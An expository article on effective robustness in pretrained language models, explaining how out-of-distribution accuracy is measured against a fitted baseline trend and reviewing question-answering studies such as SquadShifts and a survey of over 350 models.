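# Effective robustness of pretrained language models: out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts

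## What effective robustness measures and how it is calculated

Effective robustness measures how well a machine-learning model performs on data from an unfamiliar source, after correcting for how good the model is at the task. The calculation uses two scores for each model. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is its score on held-out examples from the same source as the task's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its score on examples of the same task from a different source. When researchers plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for many models, the points usually fall close to one line. A model's effective robustness is its vertical distance from that line, positive above it and negative below.

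Researchers developed effective robustness for image classifiers around 2020 and soon applied it to pretrained language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text in a very large general corpus before they are trained for a particular task. The measure is of practical interest because the people who use a model seldom write like the people who wrote its test set. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) still describes modern language models as brittle on data that differs from their training data.

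### Test sets and ways of adapting a model

Most of the question-answering evidence uses SQuAD, a dataset from 2016 whose answers are spans of Wikipedia passages. One passage says that the University of Notre Dame's nine student media outlets include three newspapers. The question is "How many student news papers are found at Notre Dame?" and the reference answer is "three". The usual metric is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 100. "Three" scores 100, "three newspapers" scores about 67 because only half of its words match, and "nine" scores 0.

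For a model that learned the task from SQuAD, a held-out SQuAD question like this one is an ID example. An OOD example would keep the task but change the source, such as a question about how many batteries a product needs, paired with a passage from an Amazon review. This is a natural distribution shift, a change in where the text comes from. Artificial edits and adversarial attacks deliberately alter existing examples, and success against them is a poor guide to success on new text or images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this for image models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to a naturally shifted test set had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

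"In-distribution" (ID) here refers to the task's training data, not the pretraining corpus, which may well contain Amazon reviews. The boundary between ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) data is less clear in language than in most fields. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of defining a distribution over natural language. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports data contamination and poor separation of ID from OOD tasks in natural-language datasets. Its experiments instead use formal languages, which are artificial languages with explicit grammar rules, because the distance between them can be computed. An OOD score for a language model is therefore best read as a score on text from another source, which may still resemble text the model was trained on.

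Pretraining by itself produces a model that continues text. Getting it to answer the Notre Dame question takes a further step, adaptation, and the choice of method turns out to matter a good deal. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared the main ones:

- **Span-prediction fine-tuning** adds a new output layer that marks where in the passage the answer starts and ends, then trains the whole model on SQuAD examples. On the Notre Dame item, both marks should land on the word "three".
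- **Prompt fine-tuning** adds no layer. The model receives the passage, the question and the word "Answer:", and training adjusts its existing weights until the text it generates next is "three". Some model families get a variant in which they fill in a blank.
- **Zero-shot prompting** uses the same layout with no task training and no examples. The model simply continues the text after "Answer:".
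- **In-context learning** puts a few solved items in front of the question, one or four in this survey, all from the SQuAD training set. The weights stay as they were.

In the same survey, few-shot fine-tuning meant training on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples instead of the full training set. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes most of the model and trains a small number of existing or added weights. A zero-shot model has seen no SQuAD training examples, so calling SQuAD its ID test set is a debatable convention.

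### Why OOD accuracy and the accuracy gap both mislead

Comparing models by OOD accuracy alone doesn't isolate robustness, because ID accuracy is a confounder. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first scores 80 percent on the standard test set and 75 percent on the shifted one, and the second scores 90 and 76 percent. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while the first model's drops only 5. The second model's higher OOD score could come entirely from being better at the original task.

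The accuracy gap, ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, is also a poor measure of robustness because it changes with ID accuracy, even among ordinary models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. The best model in their comparison scored 98.4 percent on the original test set and 95.5 percent on the new one, a gap of 2.9 points. An older method, random features, scored 85.6 and 73.1 percent, a gap of 12.5 points. The second gap is more than four times the first, but a single line relating new accuracy to original accuracy across all the models predicts both new scores to within two points. The difference in gaps is therefore about what the difference in ID accuracy predicts. In the extreme case, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes scores about 10 percent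 on both tests, so its gap is about zero.

### The definition

Taori and colleagues proposed to measure each model against what its ID accuracy leads one to expect. The first step is to pick a group of baseline models and fit a line to their scores after stretching both axes:

logit(OOD) = w · logit(ID) + b

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), with accuracy written as a fraction, and w and b are the slope and intercept that ordinary linear regression returns. The second step is to predict the OOD accuracy of the model under study from its ID accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write this baseline function out as

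β(ID) = expit(w · logit(ID) + b)

where expit, the inverse of the logit, turns the result back into an accuracy. The last step is a subtraction:

effective robustness = OOD − β(ID)

Researchers fit the line on the logit scale but subtract predicted from actual out-of-distribution accuracy on the ordinary scale, so effective robustness is in percentage points. A model 0.4 above the line on the logit scale gains about 10 points if its predicted accuracy is 50 percent, but only about 1.6 points if it is 95 percent. Effective robustness therefore cannot be large when predicted accuracy is close to 100 percent.

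Stretching the axes keeps a linear fit from predicting accuracies below 0 or above 100 percent. Recht and colleagues' raw fit for CIFAR-10, new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7, gives a negative new accuracy for any model with an original accuracy below about 43 percent. The logit spreads out the values near 0 and 100 percent so that the scale has no upper or lower limit. The probit, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, is close to interchangeable with the logit in practice. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the linear trends substantially more precise with either scaling than without.

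*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) compares fits for ImageNet, the standard large image benchmark. A straight line fitted to the raw accuracies explains 98.8 percent of the variance, and the probit line explains about 99.7 percent. The difference matters because the raw line misses its worst-fitting model by 4.4 points, more than the effective robustness in most claims of progress on ImageNet. The same paper also shows that a line made of two straight pieces fits about as well as the probit line, so the good probit fit may be partly a coincidence. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that the relation stays curved even on the probit scale for datasets with spurious correlations (misleading cues that happen to go with the right answer). In those cases, a model's distance from a straight line is partly due to the line's poor fit.

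### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B form the baseline group. Their ID accuracies have logits of 1.39 and 2.20, and their OOD accuracies have logits of 0.41 and 1.05. The line through these points has a slope w of about 0.79 and an intercept b of about −0.69. Models C and D are under study.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Accuracy gap | Predicted OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
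|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| B (baseline) | 90 | 74 | 16 | 74 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 10 | 49.5 | +10.5 |
| D | 95 | 82 | 13 | 83.7 | −1.7 |

For model C, logit(0.70) is about 0.85. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives −0.02, which expit converts to a predicted OOD accuracy of 49.5 percent. C actually scores 60 percent, about 10.5 points above the trend. Model D, with 95 percent ID accuracy, lies about 1.7 points below the trend, even though its accuracy gap is smaller than either baseline model's. D is still the best of the four for use on the shifted data because it has the highest OOD accuracy.

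The choice of scale determines whether model D falls above or below the trend. On untransformed axes, the line through A and B has a slope of 1.4 and predicts 81 percent for D, which puts D one point above the trend. The probit scale gives about +11.1 for C and −1.3 for D, close to the logit result. It seems safest to treat a value of one or two points from a single model as inconclusive.

### Relative robustness

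A model with high effective robustness can still perform poorly. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, stress that effective robustness is distinct from absolute OOD accuracy and that an ideal model is high in both. Suppose that, in the example, a training method meant to make model B more robust turned it into model C. C lies 10.5 points above the trend, but its OOD accuracy is 14 points lower than B's, so the method would not be worth using.

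Taori and colleagues therefore define a companion measure, relative robustness, which doesn't use the baseline trend. It is the OOD accuracy of a model with an intervention minus the OOD accuracy of the same model without it. In the example, it is 60 − 74 = −14 points. Their testbed includes real cases like this. On a test of small changes between video frames, variants of ResNet-50, a common image network, that had undergone adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the classifier) had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. A useful intervention needs to be positive on both measures, but Taori and colleagues found few models that met this condition and none with large values of both.

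### Who chooses the baseline

The definition gives researchers considerable freedom in choosing the baseline models. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 "standard" models out of 204, excluding any that were designed for robustness or trained on data beyond the usual ImageNet set. Awadalla and colleagues used fully fine-tuned question-answering models, which were themselves pretrained. An effective robustness of zero therefore means something different in the two studies. A language model on the question-answering line may owe a great deal to pretraining, since zero there means only that it does no better out of distribution than fully fine-tuned pretrained models with the same in-distribution accuracy.

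Changing the baseline group in the invented example would change the results even though every model's scores stayed the same. With B and C as the baseline instead of A and B, the line would predict 80.2 percent for model D. D would then lie 1.8 points above the line, and A would lie 6 points below it.

The choice of baseline models is less arbitrary than this suggests, for two reasons. First, ordinary differences between models tend to move them along the line rather than off it. Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1 to 80 percent of the training set, and also varied model size, regularisation and training time. The models all stayed on the same line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) relies on this property to rule out training-set size as the source of the robustness of CLIP, a model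 trained on images with captions. If more data of the same kind leaves a model on the line, a model well off the line must differ in some other respect. Second, researchers can check whether the proposed baseline models follow a single trend. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, Miller and colleagues found that models with ImageNet pretraining followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another, so a single line fitted to both groups would have described neither.

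The baseline models also have to span the in-distribution accuracies of the models being evaluated. In the example, models C and D both fall outside the baseline's 80 to 90 percent range, so their predicted out-of-distribution accuracies are extrapolations. Andreassen and colleagues added several low-accuracy models to their image baseline because they were evaluating models early in training. The same problem arises in language whenever a study compares weak zero-shot models with strong fine-tuned ones.

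Sampling error also limits how small an effective robustness can be detected. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test examples, the 95 percent confidence interval on an accuracy is at most about one percentage point either way. Some question-answering test sets are much smaller. The one that Awadalla and colleagues took from RACE, a collection of English exams from China, has 674 questions, so by the same calculation the interval at 50 percent accuracy is nearly four points either way. They reduced this error by averaging over 15 OOD test sets. Randomness in training seems to matter less. When they fine-tuned one model, RoBERTa Large, six times with different data orders and starting weights, its average effective robustness hardly changed.

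### From ImageNet to language

The idea of effective robustness goes back to a worry about overused benchmarks. By 2019 researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost ten years, so rising scores might have reflected those particular images more than real progress. Recht and colleagues built new versions of both test sets from the original image sources, following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. If tuning to the old test sets had been the main cause of the drop, the newest models should have gained the least on the new ones.

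Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and showed that a small change in how images are selected can make them so. They assembled three correctly labeled versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, varying only how readily human annotators had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one version and 2.1 points higher for another. This is a strong reason to distrust any single accuracy gap, since a good part of it may come from choices that the makers of the test set barely noticed.

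Taori and colleagues then used the line as a baseline for measuring robustness, and found that most of the robustness methods they tried gave no improvement over it on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which in two cases gave gains of 2.1 and 1.1 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test. More data did not always help, though, and one model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23. Miller and colleagues extended the linear pattern to satellite images and other tasks, and report that earlier reconstructions of test sets, including SQuAD, had also shown it. Researchers only partly understand why the pattern is linear.

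Awadalla and colleagues applied the measure to language models on a large scale in 2022, with SQuAD as the ID test and 15 other question-answering datasets as OOD tests. Researchers have since asked whether pretrained language models lie above the trend, and which choices put them there. The candidates are model size, pretraining text, prompting instead of training, the examples in the prompt, and the amount and variety of fine-tuning data. These are hard to separate by comparing existing models, because the models that people prompt also tend to be the largest and to have been pretrained on the most text.

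## How SQuAD leaderboard models scored on newly collected test sets

The SQuAD leaderboard ranked question-answering models from 2016 onwards, a period when pretrained models replaced older ones. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) collected four new test sets using the SQuAD procedure and ran more than 100 leaderboard models on them. These test sets, now known as SquadShifts, allow a first check on whether pretrained models are more robust than older ones or only better at SQuAD.

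### Building the test sets

Earlier researchers had tested SQuAD models on other question-answering datasets. Those datasets differ from SQuAD in several ways, such as who wrote the questions and what instructions they were given, so a lower score could have several causes. Even human F1 scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles.

Miller and colleagues built four new test sets using the SQuAD procedure, changing only the passages. For the first, they drew 48 new Wikipedia articles from the same list of 10,000 used for SQuAD, in versions from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The other three use New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's and gave crowdworkers the same interface, instructions and inflation-adjusted pay,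 with the same qualifications required. One worker wrote and answered up to five questions about each paragraph, and at least two others also answered them. The Wikipedia set has 7,938 questions and the others have about 10,000 each.

The questions in the new test sets look much like SQuAD's. In one New York Times passage, someone recalls the large families in his neighbourhood and mentions Robert F. Kennedy's "11 kids". The question for that passage is how many kids Kennedy had.

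Two details of the procedure changed. The platform that had managed the original task no longer existed, and workers took at most five paragraphs at a time instead of a whole article. The new Wikipedia set controls for such differences because it has the same source as SQuAD. F1 on it was only 1.5 points lower on average, and 95 percent of the models scored within 2.7 points of their SQuAD result. The much larger drops on the other test sets must therefore come mainly from the change in text.

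### Model and human scores

The leaderboard required researchers to upload working models, so Miller and colleagues could run each one with its original weights and settings. The models' SQuAD scores ranged from 54.7 to 95.1.

They also wanted a better human baseline than crowdworkers, who don't know how much detail a SQuAD answer usually contains. Three of the researchers practised on 500 training questions, checking their answers against the reference answers. They then answered about 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set (its public held-out questions) and about 1,000 from each new test set.

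| New test set | Average model drop (F1) | Average human drop (F1) | Slope, raw F1 | R², raw F1 | Slope, probit | R², probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The raw slope is how many F1 points models gained on the new test set for each point gained on SQuAD. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains, and it equals 1 for a perfect fit.

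People's scores fell about as much on the new Wikipedia questions as on the Reddit and Amazon ones, so the change of source seems to have had almost no effect on them. Models lost 14 to 17 points on Reddit and Amazon. On Amazon, the highest score by a leaderboard model was 87.2 and the human average was 92.1, so the questions there can't simply be unanswerable. The human figures are less precise than the models', since each person's score on 1,000 questions is uncertain by more than a point either way.

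The Wikipedia results also help show whether repeated use of a benchmark leads models to overfit it. As with the rebuilt image test sets, gains on the old test carried over to the new one, even for the best models. The slope of new scores against old ones is slightly below 1 because stronger models lost a little more. XLNet dropped 2.7 points, while BiDAF, a much older model, dropped only 0.7. Mild overfitting could produce that pattern, but people, who had not tuned anything to the test, also lost 2.7 points.

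A model's SQuAD score predicts its score on all four new test sets well, so the prediction can serve as a baseline for measuring effective robustness. The prediction is less accurate for adversarial changes. When Miller and colleagues ran the models on AddSent, an attack that appends misleading sentences to the passage, the linear fit explained only 73 percent of the variation in F1.

XLNet was an outlier on the New York Times set, one of the natural shifts. It had the highest SQuAD F1 score of any model, 95.1, but lost 10.7 points on the new set and fell from first place to 34th. XLNET-123, a variant with a SQuAD score of 94.9, lost only 2.2 points, so two versions of one pretrained model can have nearly equal ID scores and still differ by more than 8 points out of distribution. XLNet's exact-match score, the percentage of its answers that are identical to a reference answer, fell by about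 40 points. Since F1 fell much less, XLNet probably often found roughly the right words but marked the wrong start or end. Miller and colleagues suspected unusual punctuation characters in the newspaper text, but replacing those characters did not eliminate the drop.

### Three explanations that failed

Reddit posts and Amazon reviews might contain more of the kinds of question that models often get wrong. To test this, Miller and colleagues scored each model on each category of question in SQuAD's development set, then averaged the scores, weighting each category by its share of the new test set. Suppose a model scores 100 when the answer is a noun phrase and 75 when it is a place. An even mix gives an average of 87.5, and a mix with 70 percent places gives 82.5, so the change in the mix accounts for a drop of 5 points.

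The test sets differ in their types of answers. The New York Times set has more answers that are people, and the Amazon set has more adjective phrases. Differences in answer type predict a loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit, but the actual loss was 14.0 points.

Next they measured how far each question's grammatical structure differs from that of the sentence containing the answer. A question that closely follows the wording of the passage has a low value. This measure has a similar distribution in all the datasets and predicts a loss of 1.9 points on Reddit.

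The reasoning that questions require looked like a better explanation for the drops. Miller and colleagues classified 192 questions from each dataset by hand. Connecting a question's wording with the passage's required world knowledge for 8.3 percent of the questions in SQuAD, 20.3 percent in Reddit and 18.8 percent in Amazon. The share of questions that required combining several sentences was 8.9 percent in SQuAD and 16.7 percent in both Amazon and the New York Times. Yet these differences predicted almost no drop, presumably because models did about as well on such questions as on the rest of SQuAD.

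All three predictions hold a model's score in each category fixed at its SQuAD value, so they account for a change in the mix of questions but not for a question about a person being harder to answer from a Reddit post than from an encyclopedia article. Most of the loss must therefore occur within the categories. Faulty questions and differences in passage length also explained little of the loss. When the researchers removed malformed questions and answers from the Amazon set by hand, average F1 changed by less than 0.1 points. Ambiguity may contribute, since models lost proportionally less on questions where all the annotators had given the same answer.

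### Did pretrained models leave the older models' line?

The lines in the table above can't answer this, because they were fitted partly to BERT and XLNet. A fairer test is to fit the line to older models and extend it to the scores of the pretrained ones. Four models from the Amazon results illustrate the method. The line runs through two of them. One is BiDAF, which dates from 2016, before large pretrained language models. The other is a version of BiDAF that adds ELMo, a set of word representations from a pretrained language model.

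| Model | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Accuracy gap | Predicted, straight line | Distance | Predicted, probit line | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 56.2 | 0 | 56.2 | 0 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 69.2 | 0 | 69.2 | 0 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 79.4 | +1.4 | 81.5 | −0.7 |
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 82.6 | +3.1 | 86.1 | −0.4 |

Whether the two pretrained models seem robust depends on the scale of the axes. Both lie above the line on the raw F1 scale, which makes them seem robust, but the same scores fall slightly below it on the probit scale.

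The two scales give different results because, when extended to a SQuAD score of 100, the straight line predicts about 90 on Amazon, while the probit line predicts 100. To reach 100, the probit line has to bend upwards, and the bend is already noticeable at SQuAD scores above 90, where the pretrained models are. In Miller and colleagues' analysis, the probit scale fits the Amazon data better, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.89. But their fits include the pretrained models, so part of the improvement may come from the probit curve passing closer to them. The data would look much the same if the trend were straight and pretraining had lifted these models above it.

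Two models are also very few to fit a baseline to, and ELMo is itself pretrained, so the line already includes some of the benefit of pretraining. The result also doesn't hold on the Reddit test set, where BERT-Large and XLNET-123 score one to two points below the straight line through the same two BiDAF models, and three to four points below the probit line.

The published scores include 79 leaderboard models that were tested on Amazon, scored between 71 and 90 on SQuAD, and are not named as versions of BERT. On Amazon, BERT-Large scored about 4 points above a rough straight-line fit to these models, and XLNET-123 about 6. With a fit on the probit scale, both are about 2 points above. The pretrained models therefore keep a small advantage over this wider baseline even on the less favourable scale. An advantage that small is inconclusive, and both predictions extend the line beyond the scores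 used to fit it.

Comparing models with equal SQuAD scores avoids the question of scale. Most versions of BERT score too high for this, but one called BERT-INDEPENDENT scored 86.7, as did DNET, an ensemble of several models, and Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, a single older model. On Amazon, BERT-INDEPENDENT scored 71.8, close to DNET's 72.0 and about 5 points above Reinforced Mnemonic Reader's 66.6. On Reddit, it scored 2 points below DNET. This is only one BERT model, and a weak one, but its results fall within the range of the others.

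Most of the leaderboard models' improvement under distribution shift accompanied improvement on SQuAD itself. XLNET-123 scored almost 30 points higher than BiDAF on the Amazon test set, and at most a few of those points are effective robustness.

### Smaller accuracy gaps on other language tasks

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion the same year in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They compared several pretrained transformers (the type of neural network behind BERT and nearly all later language models) with older methods on seven datasets covering sentiment, sentence similarity, reading comprehension and textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). The simplest older method, bag-of-words, ignores word order. The others use word2vec or GloVe to represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, then combine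 these lists by averaging them or with a small neural network.

To create shifts, they split datasets by source or paired similar ones. Models trained on long IMDb film reviews by ordinary viewers, for example, had to judge short reviews by critics from a dataset called SST-2. The pretrained models usually had smaller accuracy gaps. On sentence similarity, one older network fell from 75.7 to 38.3 when the sentences came from descriptions of videos instead of photographs, while RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining data, went from 94.2 to 94.3. (These scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.)

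The evidence varies across the seven datasets. The published results for entailment and Amazon reviews cover only transformers, so they can't be used to compare transformers with older models. For restaurant reviews, all the drops are small, and transformers don't consistently lose less than older models. Among models trained on reviews of American restaurants and tested on reviews of Chinese ones, RoBERTa lost 2.2 points and one of the older networks gained 0.4. In reading comprehension, the gap depends heavily on the test set. The older model lost 9.3 points going from CNN articles to Daily Mail articles and gained 6.2 in the opposite direction, which suggests that the Daily Mail questions are just harder.

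A model can also have a smaller gap without any effective robustness. On the Amazon test set for SQuAD, each additional point on SQuAD goes with 1.36 additional points on Amazon, so the gap shrinks by 0.36 points for every point of SQuAD progress. A model that stayed exactly on this line would narrow the gap by about 6 points in going from BiDAF's SQuAD score to XLNET-123's. The probit line through the two BiDAF models implies a steeper decline, from 21.0 points to 8.8. XLNET-123's actual gap is 9.2 points, so it shows no effective robustness relative to the probit line, even though its gap is less than half of BiDAF's.

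Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They call it a flawed explanation that pretrained models are "simply more accurate", because higher accuracy doesn't reliably reduce the gap. That is too quick as a general reply, since higher accuracy did go with smaller gaps on the Reddit and Amazon sets for SQuAD. But their film-review results contain better evidence, because some of the older models there match BERT's ID accuracy:

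| Model trained on IMDb | IMDb accuracy (ID) | SST-2 accuracy (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with word2vec | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 91.0 | 80.0 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) with GloVe | 91.3 | 79.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 |

BERT Base is less than one point better on IMDb but about 5 to 8 points better on SST-2. No plausible baseline line is steep enough for the small ID gain to explain the OOD gain, and the choice of scale hardly matters when the ID scores are so close. The same comparison isn't possible in the reverse direction, because no older model trained on SST-2 came within 4 points of BERT Base on SST-2.

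Results on sentence similarity suggest a still larger effect. After training on video descriptions, BERT Base scored 92.4 on video descriptions and the best older network scored 87.4. On photograph captions they scored 85.8 and 51.9, so BERT's lead grew from 5 points to 34. Pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because the older networks encoded each sentence separately and then compared the results, whereas the standard procedure for BERT feeds both sentences to the model together.

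The advantage of pretrained models over older ones therefore seems to depend on the task and the shift. It is clear for film reviews and sentence similarity, but small or absent for SQuAD models on new sources. Different baselines could explain part of this difference. The film-review comparison uses simple older methods that the researchers trained themselves, while the models on the SQuAD leaderboard came out of several years of competition, and some of them used ELMo.

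Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger pretrained models were not more robust by their measure. BERT Large lost 5.3 points from SST-2 to IMDb and BERT Base lost 4.4, even though BERT Large had the higher ID accuracy. They also report that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points from CNN to Daily Mail articles, against 6.6 for BERT Base. But its ID score was 8 points lower, so a larger gap is not surprising, and on restaurant reviews it was often more robust than BERT Base. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's smaller gaps to its larger and more varied pretraining data. On film reviews, though, RoBERTa also had higher ID accuracy than BERT Large, which could also explain its smaller gap there.

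The amount of pretraining text can't be the whole reason for the advantage over older methods, because BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the older GloVe on about 840 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the pretraining task may also matter, since image models that learned from unlabelled images also generalised better.

*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) later compared 10 models and found that pretrained transformers were less robust to noisy data than bag-of-words models and older networks. This doesn't contradict the film-review comparison, which tested a change of source rather than noise, but it suggests that the film-review result may not hold for every way in which data can differ from the training set.

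## What a survey of 350 question-answering models found

The models on the SQuAD leaderboard were trained on SQuAD, so their scores don't cover pretrained models that are prompted instead. Awadalla and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2022, using more than 350 pretrained models and 15 OOD test sets. Most differences between the models had little effect on robustness, but prompted models scored well above the trend for fine-tuned ones. The two groups also differed in other ways, such as size, which makes it less clear that prompting caused the difference.

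### Models and test sets

The models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and belonged to three types of transformer. Encoder-only models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, represent each token using the tokens on both sides of it. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2, GPT-J and OPT, predict each token from the ones before it. Encoder-decoder models, here T5 and BART, process the passage and question with an encoder and generate the answer with a decoder.

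Each model's ID score was its F1 on SQuAD's development set, and its OOD score was its average F1 on the 15 other test sets. The baseline trend was the line for fully fine-tuned models.

Four of the OOD test sets are from SquadShifts. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, prepared the other 11 by converting existing datasets to SQuAD's format, in which the answer is a span of the passage. The passage lengths below are their averages.

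| Test set | Text | Questions | Average passage length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia | 10,570 | 137 |
| New-Wiki (SquadShifts) | Wikipedia | 7,938 | similar to SQuAD |
| New York Times (SquadShifts) | Newspaper articles | 10,065 | similar to SQuAD |
| Reddit (SquadShifts) | Reddit posts | 9,803 | similar to SQuAD |
| Amazon (SquadShifts) | Product reviews | 9,885 | similar to SQuAD |
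| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia, with questions made from templates | 2,948 | 30 |
| NaturalQuestions | Wikipedia, with questions from Google searches | 12,836 | 153 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,904 | 232 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 1,503 | 243 |
| BioASQ | Medical articles | 1,504 | 248 |
| RACE | English exams from China | 674 | 349 |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | 4,212 | 599 |
| TextbookQA | School science textbooks | 1,503 | 657 |
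| DuoRC | Movie plots | 1,501 | 681 |
| SearchQA | Google results for *Jeopardy!* questions | 16,980 | 749 |
| TriviaQA | Bing results for trivia questions | 7,785 | 784 |

The 11 converted sets differ from SQuAD in question style and difficulty as well as in the source of their text, and the average OOD score reflects all of these differences. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote each question while looking at the passage, but in seven of these sets the questions originated independently of the passages. The conversion also introduced differences. For example, Fisch and colleagues removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions in RACE and TextbookQA, which can leave a question with more than one correct answer.

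Almost every model scored lower on the OOD average than on SQuAD. The drop was largest for the models with the best SQuAD scores, all of them fully fine-tuned.

### Choices that left models on the trend

Architecture made no visible difference. Awadalla and colleagues added a span-prediction layer to encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models and fine-tuned them, and all three types fell on the same trend. They had different pretraining corpora, so a less helpful corpus could have hidden the advantage of a more robust architecture. It would be a coincidence if the two effects cancelled out across all three types, but the survey can't rule it out.

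To isolate model size, the survey compared fine-tuned models within the BERT family and within the GPT-2 family, where the architecture and pretraining corpus stay the same. Effective robustness was not strongly correlated with the number of parameters. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that size had little effect on average robustness in question answering. But the survey's comparison doesn't cover the largest prompted models, because the largest GPT-2 model has about 1.5 billion parameters and the largest model in the survey has 175 billion.

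None of the parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods in the survey, which leave most of the pretrained weights unchanged, was noticeably more or less robust than training all the weights. The survey included two kinds of adapter, which are small trainable layers placed inside the network; prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors that the model processes ahead of the text; and LoRA, which trains a small correction to the existing weight matrices. The result held both with a span-prediction layer and with prompt fine-tuning. These methods had seemed a promising way to keep whatever robustness pretraining provides, but freezing most of a model's weights doesn't seem to be enough to make it more robust.

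Models trained with RXF and FreeLB, two methods designed to improve robustness, also stayed on the trend. RXF adds random noise to the input during training and penalises the model for changing its output in response. FreeLB searches for small changes to the input that increase the training error and trains the model on them. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that these methods may have failed here because earlier work had not tested them on question answering. Another possible reason is that the methods protect against small artificial changes, while the 15 test sets contain entirely different passages and questions. Taori and colleagues had found a similar mismatch for images.

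The random seed had little effect on average either, across six runs of RoBERTa Large. This matters because the survey includes only one run of each fully fine-tuned model. The seed could still have a large effect on individual test sets, since averaging over 15 sets can obscure a large change on one of them.

These comparisons are good evidence against large effects, but a difference of a point or two in average F1 would be hard to see on a scatter plot with several hundred points.

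### Prompting and prompt fine-tuning

Zero-shot prompting and in-context learning both put models well above the baseline trend. Among the in-context models, SQuAD scores still predicted out-of-distribution scores accurately, but the trend line was higher than the one for fine-tuned models. Awadalla and colleagues repeated each in-context test with three random choices of examples, except for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, which they tested only once for each number of examples.

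Prompt fine-tuning had a smaller effect, but few-shot prompt fine-tuned models were still more robust than any other models whose weights changed during adaptation. Models trained on equally few examples with a span-prediction layer stayed close to the baseline trend, so a small training set alone does not explain the advantage of prompt fine-tuning.

Awadalla and colleagues propose that prompt fine-tuning preserves some of the robustness the model has before fine-tuning. A pretrained model can already generate an answer as text, so fine-tuning only has to adjust that ability. A span-prediction layer starts with no useful weights and has to learn from SQuAD alone how to turn the model's representations into answers.

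The evidence is less clear for prompt fine-tuning on the full training set. Awadalla and colleagues describe prompt fine-tuning in general as more robust than span prediction, but they list only the few-shot version in their summary of exceptions to the trend. The advantage of few-shot GPT models shrank as the number of training examples grew, so little of it may remain after full training.

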